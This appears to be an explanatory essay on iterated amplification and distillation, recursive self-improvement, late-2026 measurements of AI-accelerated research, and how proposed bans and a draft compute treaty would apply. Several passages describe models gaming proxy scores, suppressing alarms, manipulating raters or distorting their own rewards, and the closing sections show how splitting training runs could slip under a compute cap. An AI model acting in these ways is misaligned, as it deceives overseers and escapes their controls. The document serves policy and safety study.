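# Iterated amplification and distillation under a ban on AI-trained AI

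## Why AI is used to train AI, and why some want that banned

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training artificial intelligence on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed it in the late 2010s as a way to keep very capable systems under human guidance. A person works with several copies of an existing AI model, and the next model learns from what they produce together. The process repeats, with AI helping to train AI each time. Companies now use AI to improve AI, which was speculative when Christiano developed his method, and some people want the practice banned. A ban on AI-trained AI, meaning any rule against using AI to train or improve AI, could also prohibit Christiano's method if regulators read it literally.

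### How a model learns

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually so that the outputs improve by some measure, which engineers call the training signal.

Training by imitation uses examples. For instance, a model guesses what is in a photograph, and the training procedure compares the guess with a person's label, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the next guess will be closer. Language models start out this way, by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text that people wrote. Imitation is fairly predictable because the model moves towards behaviour that somebody has already shown. For the same reason, it tends to leave the model about as good as whoever supplied the examples.

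Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, needs no examples. The model tries something, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to know how to do the task as long as a person or program can tell a good result from a bad one. The model can therefore discover strategies that no person showed it. The drawback is that the result depends on the score, because training pushes the model towards whatever the score measures.

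The teacher is whatever supplies the examples or scores, and the student is the model being trained. The teacher may be a person, a few lines of code that count points in a game, or another model. Because people are slow, developers often ask them to rate a sample of outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then use that model to score later outputs. Developers also use a large, slow system as the teacher for a smaller or faster one, which learns to reproduce its behaviour. This is called distillation.

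### Work that nobody can mark

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. Other tasks have no such source because they are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can perform them or take in enough of the situation to judge how someone else performed them.

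Christiano and his co-authors use the security of a large computer network as an example, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) develops it. Suppose a company asks a model to protect a network of several thousand machines. The model returns a long list of changes and an assurance that the network is now safe. An engineer can judge whether one line in a log file seems suspicious, but no engineer can read all the logs, check every change, and work out whether a small weakness in a router combines with another in a server to let an attacker through. So nobody can tell whether the model's answer deserves a high score. A break-in would eventually show that the network wasn't safe, but one result after many months is far too little to train on. Christiano and his co-authors make the same point about economic policy, where several years of growth figures might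 show who was right, but far too slowly to be useful for training.

The company could instead score something easier to measure, such as the number of security alarms, and reward the model when there are fewer. A model under strong pressure to reduce alarms may learn to secure the network, but it may also learn to suppress the alarms. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises reported user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. Such a system might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Weak models do limited harm with a bad score because they are bad at exploiting it. The problem grows as models become more capable, and it is worst when a model does things its supervisors cannot understand.

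Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot evaluate unaided. Many of these methods use AI to help supervise, because human time and understanding are scarce, while copies of a model are fast and plentiful. This is the simplest form of the safety case for letting AI train AI.

### Christiano's answer and its model in Go

Iterated amplification assumes that someone who cannot judge a large task may still be able to split it into smaller ones and combine the results. In the network example, OpenAI suggests that a person could ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Copies of the current model answer these questions, and the person combines the answers. The person and the copies together form the amplified system, which is slower than a single copy but should be better at the task. A student model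 then learns to match the amplified system's results by itself, copies of the student take over as the helpers, and the next round begins. Many of the designs in Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on this scheme.

The clearest working example of a similar method is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that mastered the board game Go in 2017 without studying human games. Christiano described the similarity that October in a short post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The program learns to estimate which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, it runs a 1,600-step search of possible continuations, using both estimates to decide which ones to explore. The search usually finds a better move than the program's first guess. Training then adjusts the program so that its first guess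 comes closer to the move the search would have chosen. Better guesses make the next search stronger, even with the same 1,600 steps, so the program then trains on better moves.

The program is trained to give immediately the answers it reaches when it has more time to search, so it can improve without a stronger player to learn from. Christiano proposed keeping this loop but replacing the search with a method suited to open-ended questions, such as breaking a question into pieces and calling the model on each.

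The rules of Go determine who wins, but iterated amplification has no such external objective. Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between their method and the family of algorithms to which AlphaGo Zero belongs. In iterated amplification, the person supplies the goal, because the only standard for a good answer lies in how they choose the subquestions and weigh the answers to them, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both sides play terribly, so the program always receives some correction from outside, whereas a question-answering model has nothing comparable.

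Christiano also required each improvement to preserve alignment, meaning that the system keeps trying to do what its overseers want. He granted that a Go-style search for some simple goal in the real world would fail this condition. But in 2017 he gave an argument for hoping that letting a well-disposed model think for longer might preserve its alignment, or even improve it.

### Good's argument

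People feared such loops long before the technology existed. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Yet he is quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* as saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

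In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out the reasoning. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that people can design, including itself. The second machine could then do the same, and so on. Chalmers noted that this argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems. He accepted that physics must stop the process somewhere, but saw little reason to think that human brains are near the limit. He also drew his conclusion only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. The defeaters he listed included disasters, lack of interest, and active prevention, which is what a ban on AI-trained AI attempts.

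Good's process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which in turn produce better ones. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) names several start-ups devoted to it and reports that the large AI companies are beginning to pursue it too. Conitzer worries mostly about the people who are supposed to be in charge. A judge deciding on bail may already hesitate to overrule a crude program that marks the defendant as high-risk. People would find it harder still to reject a superhuman system's assessment that an even more capable successor is safe. They might keep approving steps long after they had stopped understanding them.

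In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group to list conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to a guarantee that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. They also had trouble defining recursive self-improvement, because it was unclear whether the term covers cases where people still carry out some of the steps and AI only speeds up the rest. Conitzer says this already seems to be happening.

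### How fast the loop was running in late 2026

The best public evidence on that point comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. From mid-August to late October 2026, its staff examined internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the two years before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI itself did, and it found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back.

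METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The doubling is an uncertain estimate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He adds that Anthropic's released models alone could still be explained by a single jump with no lasting change of speed, but the unreleased models rule that out. The measurements cover tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and messier work may have sped up less. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,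 because Anthropic said it could help other developers go faster.

To double overall progress, AI must multiply researchers' labour by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 or 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers on which to test ideas. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. The requirement also rises over time because the easy discoveries are made first. Cotra estimates that it is about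 ten times as much labour, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, or the company expects it to be, and AI is plausibly the cause. Days later, in an amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models were already past the early warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

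### One loop, two readings

METR measured how much AI speeds up the research that goes into building Anthropic's next model. In Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, the model instead answers questions, and a person turns the answers into lessons for its successor. Both fit the description "AI systems improving AI systems", and both are supposed to repeat, with each generation helping to make a more capable one. Christiano relies on this repetition to extend human supervision to tasks that no person could supervise alone. Anyone who finds Good's argument convincing will think this repetition has to be stopped.

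Dario Amodei has been associated with both views. He was the third author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, when he worked at OpenAI. In September 2026, as chief executive of Anthropic, he published an essay on the dangers of AI that builds the next generation of AI. Chan and Huamani quote him as saying that using AI this way "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

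## How iterated amplification works, step by step

Christiano's loop alternates between two operations, amplification and distillation. Write H for the person, A for the current model, and Amp(H, A) for the amplified system that H forms with several copies of A. Distill(Amp(H, A)) then stands for the student trained to match that system. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, the whole loop fits on one line:

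Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amp(H, Aₙ))

Here n counts the rounds, so A₀ is the first model, A₁ the next, and so on.

### One round

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. In the plainest version of the method, the work goes like this:

1. H answers a batch of questions alone, because there is no useful model to consult yet. This produces pairs of questions and answers. A training program adjusts the weights of a first model, A₀, until it answers much as H would.
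2. H takes a new question and writes a subquestion, which a copy of A₀ answers. H reads the reply, writes another subquestion, and carries on up to a fixed number before writing a final answer. This produces a transcript containing the question, every subquestion and reply, and the answer. No weights change.
3. The training program takes only the question and the final answer from each transcript. It adjusts the student's weights until the student gives such answers directly, without subquestions and without H. The copies of A₀ keep the weights they had.
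4. Engineers retire A₀ and make copies of the student, now called A₁, for H to consult. This step produces no data and changes no weights. H goes back to step 2 with harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues skip the first step and start from a model with random weights, which has much the same effect. H asks the model subquestions but gets gibberish back, so H can answer only what a person can answer without help. The model learns to copy those simple answers. H then starts to get useful replies and can answer slightly harder questions. In OpenAI's description, people first demonstrate small tasks, then split slightly larger ones into pieces that the model has already learned to do.

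The designer also has to choose a set of training questions broad enough to include whatever H is likely to ask along the way. A model trained only on questions about whole transport systems will answer poorly when H asks what a kilometre of track costs.

H can also answer a question without reading all the material it depends on. For example, a question about the largest risks in a design may come with a hundred-page document. Christiano and colleagues would let H look at small parts of the document and delegate narrower questions, until each question concerns a single fact that H can look up. A person could then direct work on material that nobody could take in as a whole, such as the logs in OpenAI's network example.

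### One question, split and put back together

Christiano's October 2016 post *Capability amplification* gives a small example. H wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the model cannot answer directly. So H asks it how people test solubility, and learns that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. H then asks separately how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre of water, and gets 360 grams and 2 kilograms. H compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

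The model had the facts but could not put them together, so H supplied the plan and the comparison. In distillation, the student sees only the original question and the final answer. After enough examples, it should be able to answer similar questions, such as which of two metals is denser, in a single step.

Most questions worth asking require more than simple arithmetic at the final step. Christiano and colleagues also work through the case of a city choosing between two designs for a public transport system. H asks the copies how useful each design would be, what it would cost, and what might go wrong. Suppose they reply that the first design costs a third more and its tunnel may open late, but it reaches two outlying districts that the second misses. H still has to decide how much those districts matter and how much risk the city should accept. The student learns these value judgements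 along with the facts.

The replies improve each round even if H keeps asking the same questions. If H asks about construction costs, A₀ gives the rough guess a person would make on a single attempt. A₁ has learned from answers that H reached using subquestions, so it should answer as if it had first looked for comparable projects and then asked how this one differs. A₂ should answer as if it had also split up each of those questions.

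H does not have to split questions well, because the student can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, which suits problems that a human team could not work on in parallel. They should be easier to coordinate than employees, because each copy is trained only to answer the question it is given. But the method assumes that H can get better answers from several copies than from one, and the loop stops making progress where splitting a question does not help at all.

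### From one consultation to 1,111

Suppose that H may ask ten subquestions per question and that distillation is perfect, so every student answers exactly as its teacher would. A₀ imitates H alone, so one call to it is equivalent to one consultation with H. In the first round, H answers a question with the help of ten calls to A₀, which is equivalent to 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 consultations, and A₁ learns to give the same answer in a single call. In the second round, each of H's ten calls is equivalent to 11 consultations, so a call to A₂ is equivalent to 1 + 10 × 11 = 111. A call to A₃ is equivalent to 1 + 10 × 111 = 1,111. After n rounds the number is (10ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/9, which passes a billion in the ninth round.

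For each question, H still asks only ten subquestions and writes one answer. If each consultation takes 15 minutes, 1,111 of them would take about 278 hours, and A₃ delivers the equivalent in one reply. The growth comes from the branching. If H could ask only one subquestion each time, the number of consultations would grow only as 1, 2, 3, 4.

The 1,111 consultations never take place. Each round splits a question only once, and the training program then discards the split. Christiano and colleagues expect the final model to approximate the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H, but not to work the way the team would. The model may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces separately is often much less efficient. This also means that nobody can inspect A₃ to read the reasoning of 1,111 people.

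The 1,111 short consultations are also not as good as one person thinking for 278 hours, because each imagined person sees only one subquestion and the replies to it, and remembers nothing from the other consultations. Perfect distillation is an idealisation too. A real student copies its teacher with some errors, and then helps to teach the next student.

### Humans consulting HCH

If the rounds went on forever with perfect distillation, they would approach an imaginary system called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. So Hugh can consult a perfect copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

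If each person asks ten subquestions, A₃ corresponds to a tree of people with four levels, containing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people. HCH is the same tree with infinitely many levels. Hubinger points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Researchers use HCH as a reference point because they can ask what it could do, and whether anyone should trust it, without considering the errors of a particular training run.

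A commenter on Christiano's post noticed that the definition doesn't guarantee a single system. It describes a fixed point, meaning a system that would stay the same if it were replaced by a perfect copy of Hugh using it to answer questions. There may be many fixed points, some of them strange. For example, if Hugh simply repeated whatever the machine told him, any answer would satisfy the definition. Building the tree from the bottom, starting with H alone and adding one level each round, avoids some of this ambiguity because it fixes the starting point. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues that under some simple assumptions this sequence converges to a single system very similar to HCH.

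HCH's abilities are also uncertain. Christiano's example of a hard task is writing a very good textbook on general relativity, using copies of a person who has never learned calculus and who each work for only one day. A day may be too short for any copy to understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who would still need to write correct sentences about it. Hubinger similarly suggests that a tree of people may be unable to reproduce flashes of insight. If HCH cannot do a task, a model trained to approach HCH by imitation has no good answers to learn from.

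### Copying answers or winning approval

In the steps above, the student learns by imitation. It can instead learn by reward, where it writes its own answer and the amplified system grades it. For the transport question, the student might recommend the first design and give its reasons. H would ask one copy of the current model to check the costs against comparable projects and another to check the passenger forecasts. H would then score the recommendation. Engineers would usually train another model to predict these scores, as they already do with human ratings.

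Hubinger calls these two versions imitative amplification and approval-based amplification. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their 2018 experiments but suspected that many important applications would use reward. Christiano has also said he prefers approval for distillation. The choice matters because a student that learns by reward can find answers that H and the copies would never have thought of, as long as they score those answers highly.

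### A line of models or a single one

The notation A₀, A₁, A₂ suggests separate models, each finished before it helps to train the next. This arrangement is easy to analyse and lets engineers make sure that ability rises gradually. However, Christiano noted in 2017 that training a series of N models could multiply the training time by N. The increase is much smaller if the early models train quickly. If each model takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier models together add at most 25% to the training time of the last one.

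Alternatively, engineers can train one model continuously and let H consult copies of it during training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018. Their model is both the student and part of its own teacher, so its training target changes as it improves. To keep training stable, they built the teacher from an average of the model's weights over the previous 1,000 training batches, which kept the teacher slightly behind the student.

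Christiano expected the continuous version to be more practical, but saw an extra danger in it when the student learns by reward, because the model helps to set its own scores. If it once learned to distort them, the distorted scores could reward further distortion. H could guard against this by sometimes judging without the model's help or by consulting an older version, though both precautions bring back something like separate generations. Training separate models leaves an inspector both a teacher and a student to examine, whereas continuous training may leave a single set of weights that changed gradually.

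### A person in every round, or a prediction of one

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* notes that the formula always keeps a human, H, in the loop. In practice, H doesn't have to be a person every time. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give after reading the replies. Four processes then run at the same time.

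| Process | Who acts | Data produced | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the person | H, with copies of A | Full transcripts | None |
| Training the predictor | Training program | None | H′ |
| Producing lessons | H′, with copies of A | Questions and final answers | None |
| Training the student | Training program | None | A |

The predictor, H′, has an easier job than the student because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines replies, not how to solve whole problems. It should therefore need far fewer human examples. In the 2018 experiments, where a hand-written program stood in for H, tens of thousands of examples were enough, whereas learning the tasks directly took tens of millions. H still has to keep providing examples after the first batch, because A's replies change as it improves and H′ has to learn how H responds to the new ones.

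Once H′ is in use, AI systems alone produce every example the student trains on. H′ asks the subquestions, copies of another model answer them, and H′ writes the final answer. People influence these examples through the transcripts used to train H′. Hubinger describes another shortcut, in which the student model takes the human's role some of the time, perhaps more often when it is confident.

Christiano expected the human's role to shrink as training progressed. In a 2018 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said the process starts with a person who is smarter than the model and can train it directly. Once the model's abilities are comparable to a person's, it becomes the overseer's assistant. By the end of training a superintelligent system, he said, the human's role would be "kind of minimal", and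 several copies of the model would oversee the model itself.

### Keeping up with unsafe AI

Christiano wanted his method to produce systems about as capable as those that other developers could build without it, and at little extra cost. He explained in the same interview that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, since a careful developer cannot go slowly while others go fast. But he added that even without rivals, people would hurry to use AI because they want nicer things next year, and he guessed that the problem would then be perhaps a third as large.

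The aim rules out some simple ways of staying safe. Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up a large part of what AI could do. Amplification is supposed to provide a third option, because a person with enough capable helpers may be able to judge the argument.

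In 2018 Christiano described an unsafe system that would plan in the style of AlphaGo Zero, searching through long sequences of actions for those whose predicted results people would rate most highly. He expected a powerful enough version to find ways of making the results look good on screen without being good. He wanted a system that was nearly as capable but did nothing terrible.

He had also put numbers on the extra training cost he would accept. Suppose that learning from an overseer's judgements, and training the model to behave well in unfamiliar situations, adds 10% to the cost of training. Suppose also that the amplified system costs 1,000 times as much to run as the student, but training needs it only once for every 10,000 times the student runs. That adds another 0.01% × 1,000 = 10%, for a total of 20%, which he said he would be happy with. Ideally the percentage would shrink towards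 zero as the underlying methods improved. In March 2017 he thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually produce systems that meant no harm and matched the best ones trained by reward.

Hubinger uses two tests to judge whether a method is competitive. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. The second is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He thinks imitating people's language could be competitive for general decision-making but probably not for fine motor control.

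If iterated amplification works as Christiano hoped, it yields models about as powerful as any that the same data and computing power could produce. A regulator drafting a ban therefore can't exempt it on the assumption that a safety method produces only modest capabilities.

### From ALBA to IDA

The idea developed over several years. In 2014 Christiano described an assistant, Arthur, who learns from an overseer, Hugh. Hugh can consult Arthur, so Hugh becomes more capable as Arthur does. Christiano called this bootstrapping. In 2016 he defined HCH and also turned the bootstrapping idea into an explicit training proposal named ALBA. *Capability amplification*, published that October, treated the problem of making a weak system stronger separately from the problem of training a fast model to match the stronger system.

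By March 2017 he saw ALBA as one way to carry out a more general plan that alternates two steps. One step turns a slow overseer into a fast but weaker model, and the other uses many runs of that model to make a slow but stronger overseer. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* added the comparison with Go later that year.

In 2018 Ajeya Cotra summarised the scheme in a guest post for Christiano and called it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Her example was a personal assistant. The first model learns to do the job roughly as a person would. The person then gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the client's budget, and uses their work to make better decisions than the person or the model could alone. In Christiano's 2017 plan, the model being trained had learned by reward. Cotra allowed any technique narrow enough to keep that model close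 to behaviour its overseer already understood, such as imitation. In October 2018 the paper by Christiano and colleagues used only imitation and shortened the name to iterated amplification.

The abbreviation IDA has since acquired a looser meaning. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, uses it to name a self-improvement technique. In a passage quoted by the critique *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, self-improvement for general intelligence is "seeing huge returns" in early 2027 thanks to IDA. Early versions had already worked for years on tasks with easily verifiable answers. Christiano designed his method for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. A legislator who knew the term only from the scenario would take IDA for exactly what a ban on AI-trained AI is meant to stop.

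## Which proposed bans would forbid it

Whether a ban forbids iterated amplification depends on which part of the process it restricts. A ban can prohibit training a model on another AI's writing, letting an AI judge the student's work and supply its reward, or letting an AI decide how training should proceed. It can also prohibit making a new model more capable than its predecessor, regardless of its teacher, or limit the computing power used in training. Christiano's loop does some of these things in every round and others only in certain versions.

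### What the loop triggers, and from which round

A₀ is easy to classify because it learns only from answers that H wrote without AI help. From the first round on, H consults copies of A₀ before answering, so AI contributes to the training data.

A ban on using AI outputs as training data might not cover the method while a person takes part in every example, because H writes the final answer and the training program discards the copies' replies. In the example about salt and sugar, the model supplied the two solubility figures, but the student learns from a sentence that H wrote. A narrow rule, covering only text that an AI generated, would allow this unless H pasted the replies into the answer. A broad rule, covering anything an AI helped to produce, would forbid it from the first round, but would also exclude a good deal of ordinary training data, since many people now write with AI help.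 Either rule would forbid the method from the round in which engineers start using the learned predictor, H′, because H′ is a model and writes the final answers itself.

A rule against AI judges would not apply to the imitation version, in which nobody grades the student. It would be relevant to the approval version from the first round. If H asks copies of A₀ to check the student's answer and then gives a score, an AI advises the judge but a person still decides. If engineers train a model to predict H's scores, an AI supplies the reward. But a ban on all AI-supplied reward would also stop companies from training on predicted human ratings, which involves no amplification, and it could even forbid the training of A₀ itself.

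In the plain form of the loop, no AI decides how the student is trained. Engineers choose the questions, the size of the student and when to stop, while the copies answer whatever H asks. But the easiest way to get suitable training questions is to collect the subquestions that H′ writes, and an AI would then be choosing some of the training questions. H could also ask the copies for advice on training the next student. The method doesn't require that, but it would be tempting once the copies knew more about machine learning than H did.

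Each round is meant to produce a better model than the last. A ban on such gains would therefore apply from the first round, whether or not a person took part and whether the student learned by imitation or reward. It would also forbid a better model that people had trained entirely by hand. It would allow a round in which copying errors cancelled the improvement, so a regulator would have to test both models to know whether anyone had broken the rule.

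Limits on computing power depend instead on the size of the training job, so a very large student could exceed a limit in the first round, while a tiny one might never exceed it.

This is harder to apply when engineers train a single model continuously, because there is no first round. If the model starts from random weights, H consults an AI from the beginning, though doing so has no effect at first.

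### "No AIs improving AIs"

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people), proposed the bluntest rule in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*: "No AIs improving AIs". The rule is one of four safety conditions in the plan, which is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years.

The word "AI" could cover a lot of harmless software, so ControlAI limited the policy to what it calls found systems, meaning AI systems "found via mathematical optimization" rather than written by people. A language model is a found system because training finds its weights, but a chess program with hand-written rules is not.

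In an online discussion of the plan, one reader doubted that the condition was worth including. The reader thought it would stop few dangers that the rest of the plan didn't already address, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. Someone from the plan's side answered that the definition made the policy much less burdensome, because it applied to a very small subset of AI activities and left most innocuous software alone. Someone then asked whether the definition covered nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, because engineers find their weights with gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights a little at a time. If so, the policy was "still fairly onerous".

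Both sides had a point, since found systems are a small share of all software but nearly all of what people now mean by AI. The definition does not exempt iterated amplification, because A₀, H′ and every student are found systems. The hand-written program that stood in for H in the 2018 experiments was not a found system, but it consulted copies of the model, which were.

A developer could still argue that, in the version with a person in every round, A₀ isn't "improving" the student, because A₀ only answers questions and H does the teaching. This defence is weak, because H consults the copies so that the student can learn more than what H can do alone. Accepting it would also make the rule easy to evade, since a company could have an employee sign each batch of lessons that an AI had written.

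The opposite reading, that any contribution counts as improvement, also has a problem. A learned spam filter that removes junk pages from a training set would be one found system improving another, so ControlAI's condition would forbid work that has gone on for years without causing alarm. On either reading, the condition most likely forbids iterated amplification from the first round, and it clearly forbids the version with a learned predictor.

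### Improvement with human approval

In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on a milder rule, one of a set of red lines with no legal force. Under this rule, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not avoid it by calling each student a separate model.

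Iterated amplification with a person in every round seems to meet this standard. H writes the answers, which counts as assistance, and engineers approve each new student when they start its training. With H′ in place, it depends on what people approve. Engineers could write a script that runs ten rounds unattended. They would have approved the series, but nobody would have looked at A₄ before it began helping to train A₅. The script breaks the red line if each new system needs its own approval, but not if one approval can cover the whole series.

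The scientists also limited what a system should be able to do, which is stricter than limiting what it does. A student from a late round that could run the whole loop unaided would violate this limit even if its developer kept people involved in every round. A₀ would be far from having that ability, but a student trained on many questions about machine learning might be close to it.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), from a later workshop, concerns AI that carries out AI research autonomously. The workshop's participants agreed on two thresholds and four policy recommendations, with steps for developers to take before their systems reach the thresholds. An approach like this would not affect early rounds of amplification, but would become relevant as the students grew more capable of research.

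### A limit on computing power

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains sample articles and describes the numbers in them as guesses.

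The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It caps post-training, the further training of a model that has already had its general training, at 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before starting them, and could carry out smaller ones freely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the main limit is below what some well-known 2025 models used.

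A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and the examples include reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and "iterative self-play". Distillation qualifies because it adjusts the student's weights. The list also comes close to naming Christiano's method, which resembles how AlphaGo Zero trained through self-play, by learning from games against itself.

Amplification alone changes no weights. The draft separately defines the methods used to create frontier models and excludes those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model", giving prompting as an example. H putting ten subquestions to copies of A is a kind of prompting. A city that only used H and the copies to choose between two transport designs would not have trained anything. But the same definition includes "data generation", so once engineers save H's answer to train a student, the conversation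 becomes part of a method for creating models.

MIRI wants more than a compute limit. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms could keep making AI more capable even if nobody trained on a large scale, so they would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development. If those restrictions follow the draft's definition of methods, a laboratory could be allowed to run a small round of amplification and distillation but not to study how to make the rounds work better.

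### Ten rounds under the treaty draft

Suppose a developer takes a language model that existed before the treaty and puts it through ten rounds, using 5 × 10²² FLOP for each distillation. Under the draft, all training of an older model counts as post-training, so the cap is 10²³ FLOP. Each round uses half the cap and five times the reporting threshold. Counted separately, the rounds are legal if the developer reports them and the agency doesn't object. Together they use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the cap, and the running total exceeds the cap in the third round.

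The draft's definitions and its article on training contain no rule for adding separate runs together. The article on chips is more careful. It forbids governments to break up clusters of chips to escape monitoring, and it does not let them rotate unmonitored chips among sites for the same purpose. The article on training has no equivalent provision against splitting one long run into several short ones. The outcome therefore depends on how the engineers organise the work:

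| How the engineers train | What the draft would count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each student starts from the previous student's weights | Ten post-training runs of 5 × 10²² | Allowed with reporting |
| Each student starts from the same older model | Ten post-training runs of 5 × 10²² | Allowed with reporting |
| One older model trains continuously | One post-training run of 5 × 10²³ | Forbidden |
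| Each student starts from random weights | Probably ten pre-training runs of 5 × 10²² | Allowed with reporting |

The first and third rows could involve the same questions, the same computing power and nearly the same final model. The developer complies with the rule in one of them by stopping nine times instead of training continuously. An inspector might argue that ten planned rounds form one iterative process despite the pauses, and the words "any computational process" allow that reading. The agency would see the training code in advance, so it would know about the plan. It could also order a pause to a whole class of training runs. But a developer reading the text in good faith could reasonably conclude that each round was a separate run.

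Drafters could close the gap by counting all the computation used to produce a model, including the training of any models that generated its data. A₁₀'s total would then be the 5 × 10²³ FLOP from the ten rounds plus the computation used to train the original model. If the original was DeepSeek-R1, the total would exceed the limit before the first round.

The draft lets chips stay outside monitored facilities if their combined capacity is below that of 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform at most 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, they would finish one of these rounds in about 73 days and all ten in about two years. The duty to report would still apply, but the agency would struggle to notice a developer who ignored it.

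The figures so far also leave out the compute used to generate the training answers. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), while generating a token takes about two. If H′ asks ten subquestions, each reply is as long as the final answer, and all the models are the same size, then the models write eleven answers for every one that the student learns from. Generating an answer takes a third as much compute as training on it, so generating all eleven takes about 3.7 times as much as the distillation. A round that uses 5 × 10²² FLOP for distillation would need another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate its training answers, so the first round alone would exceed the cap.

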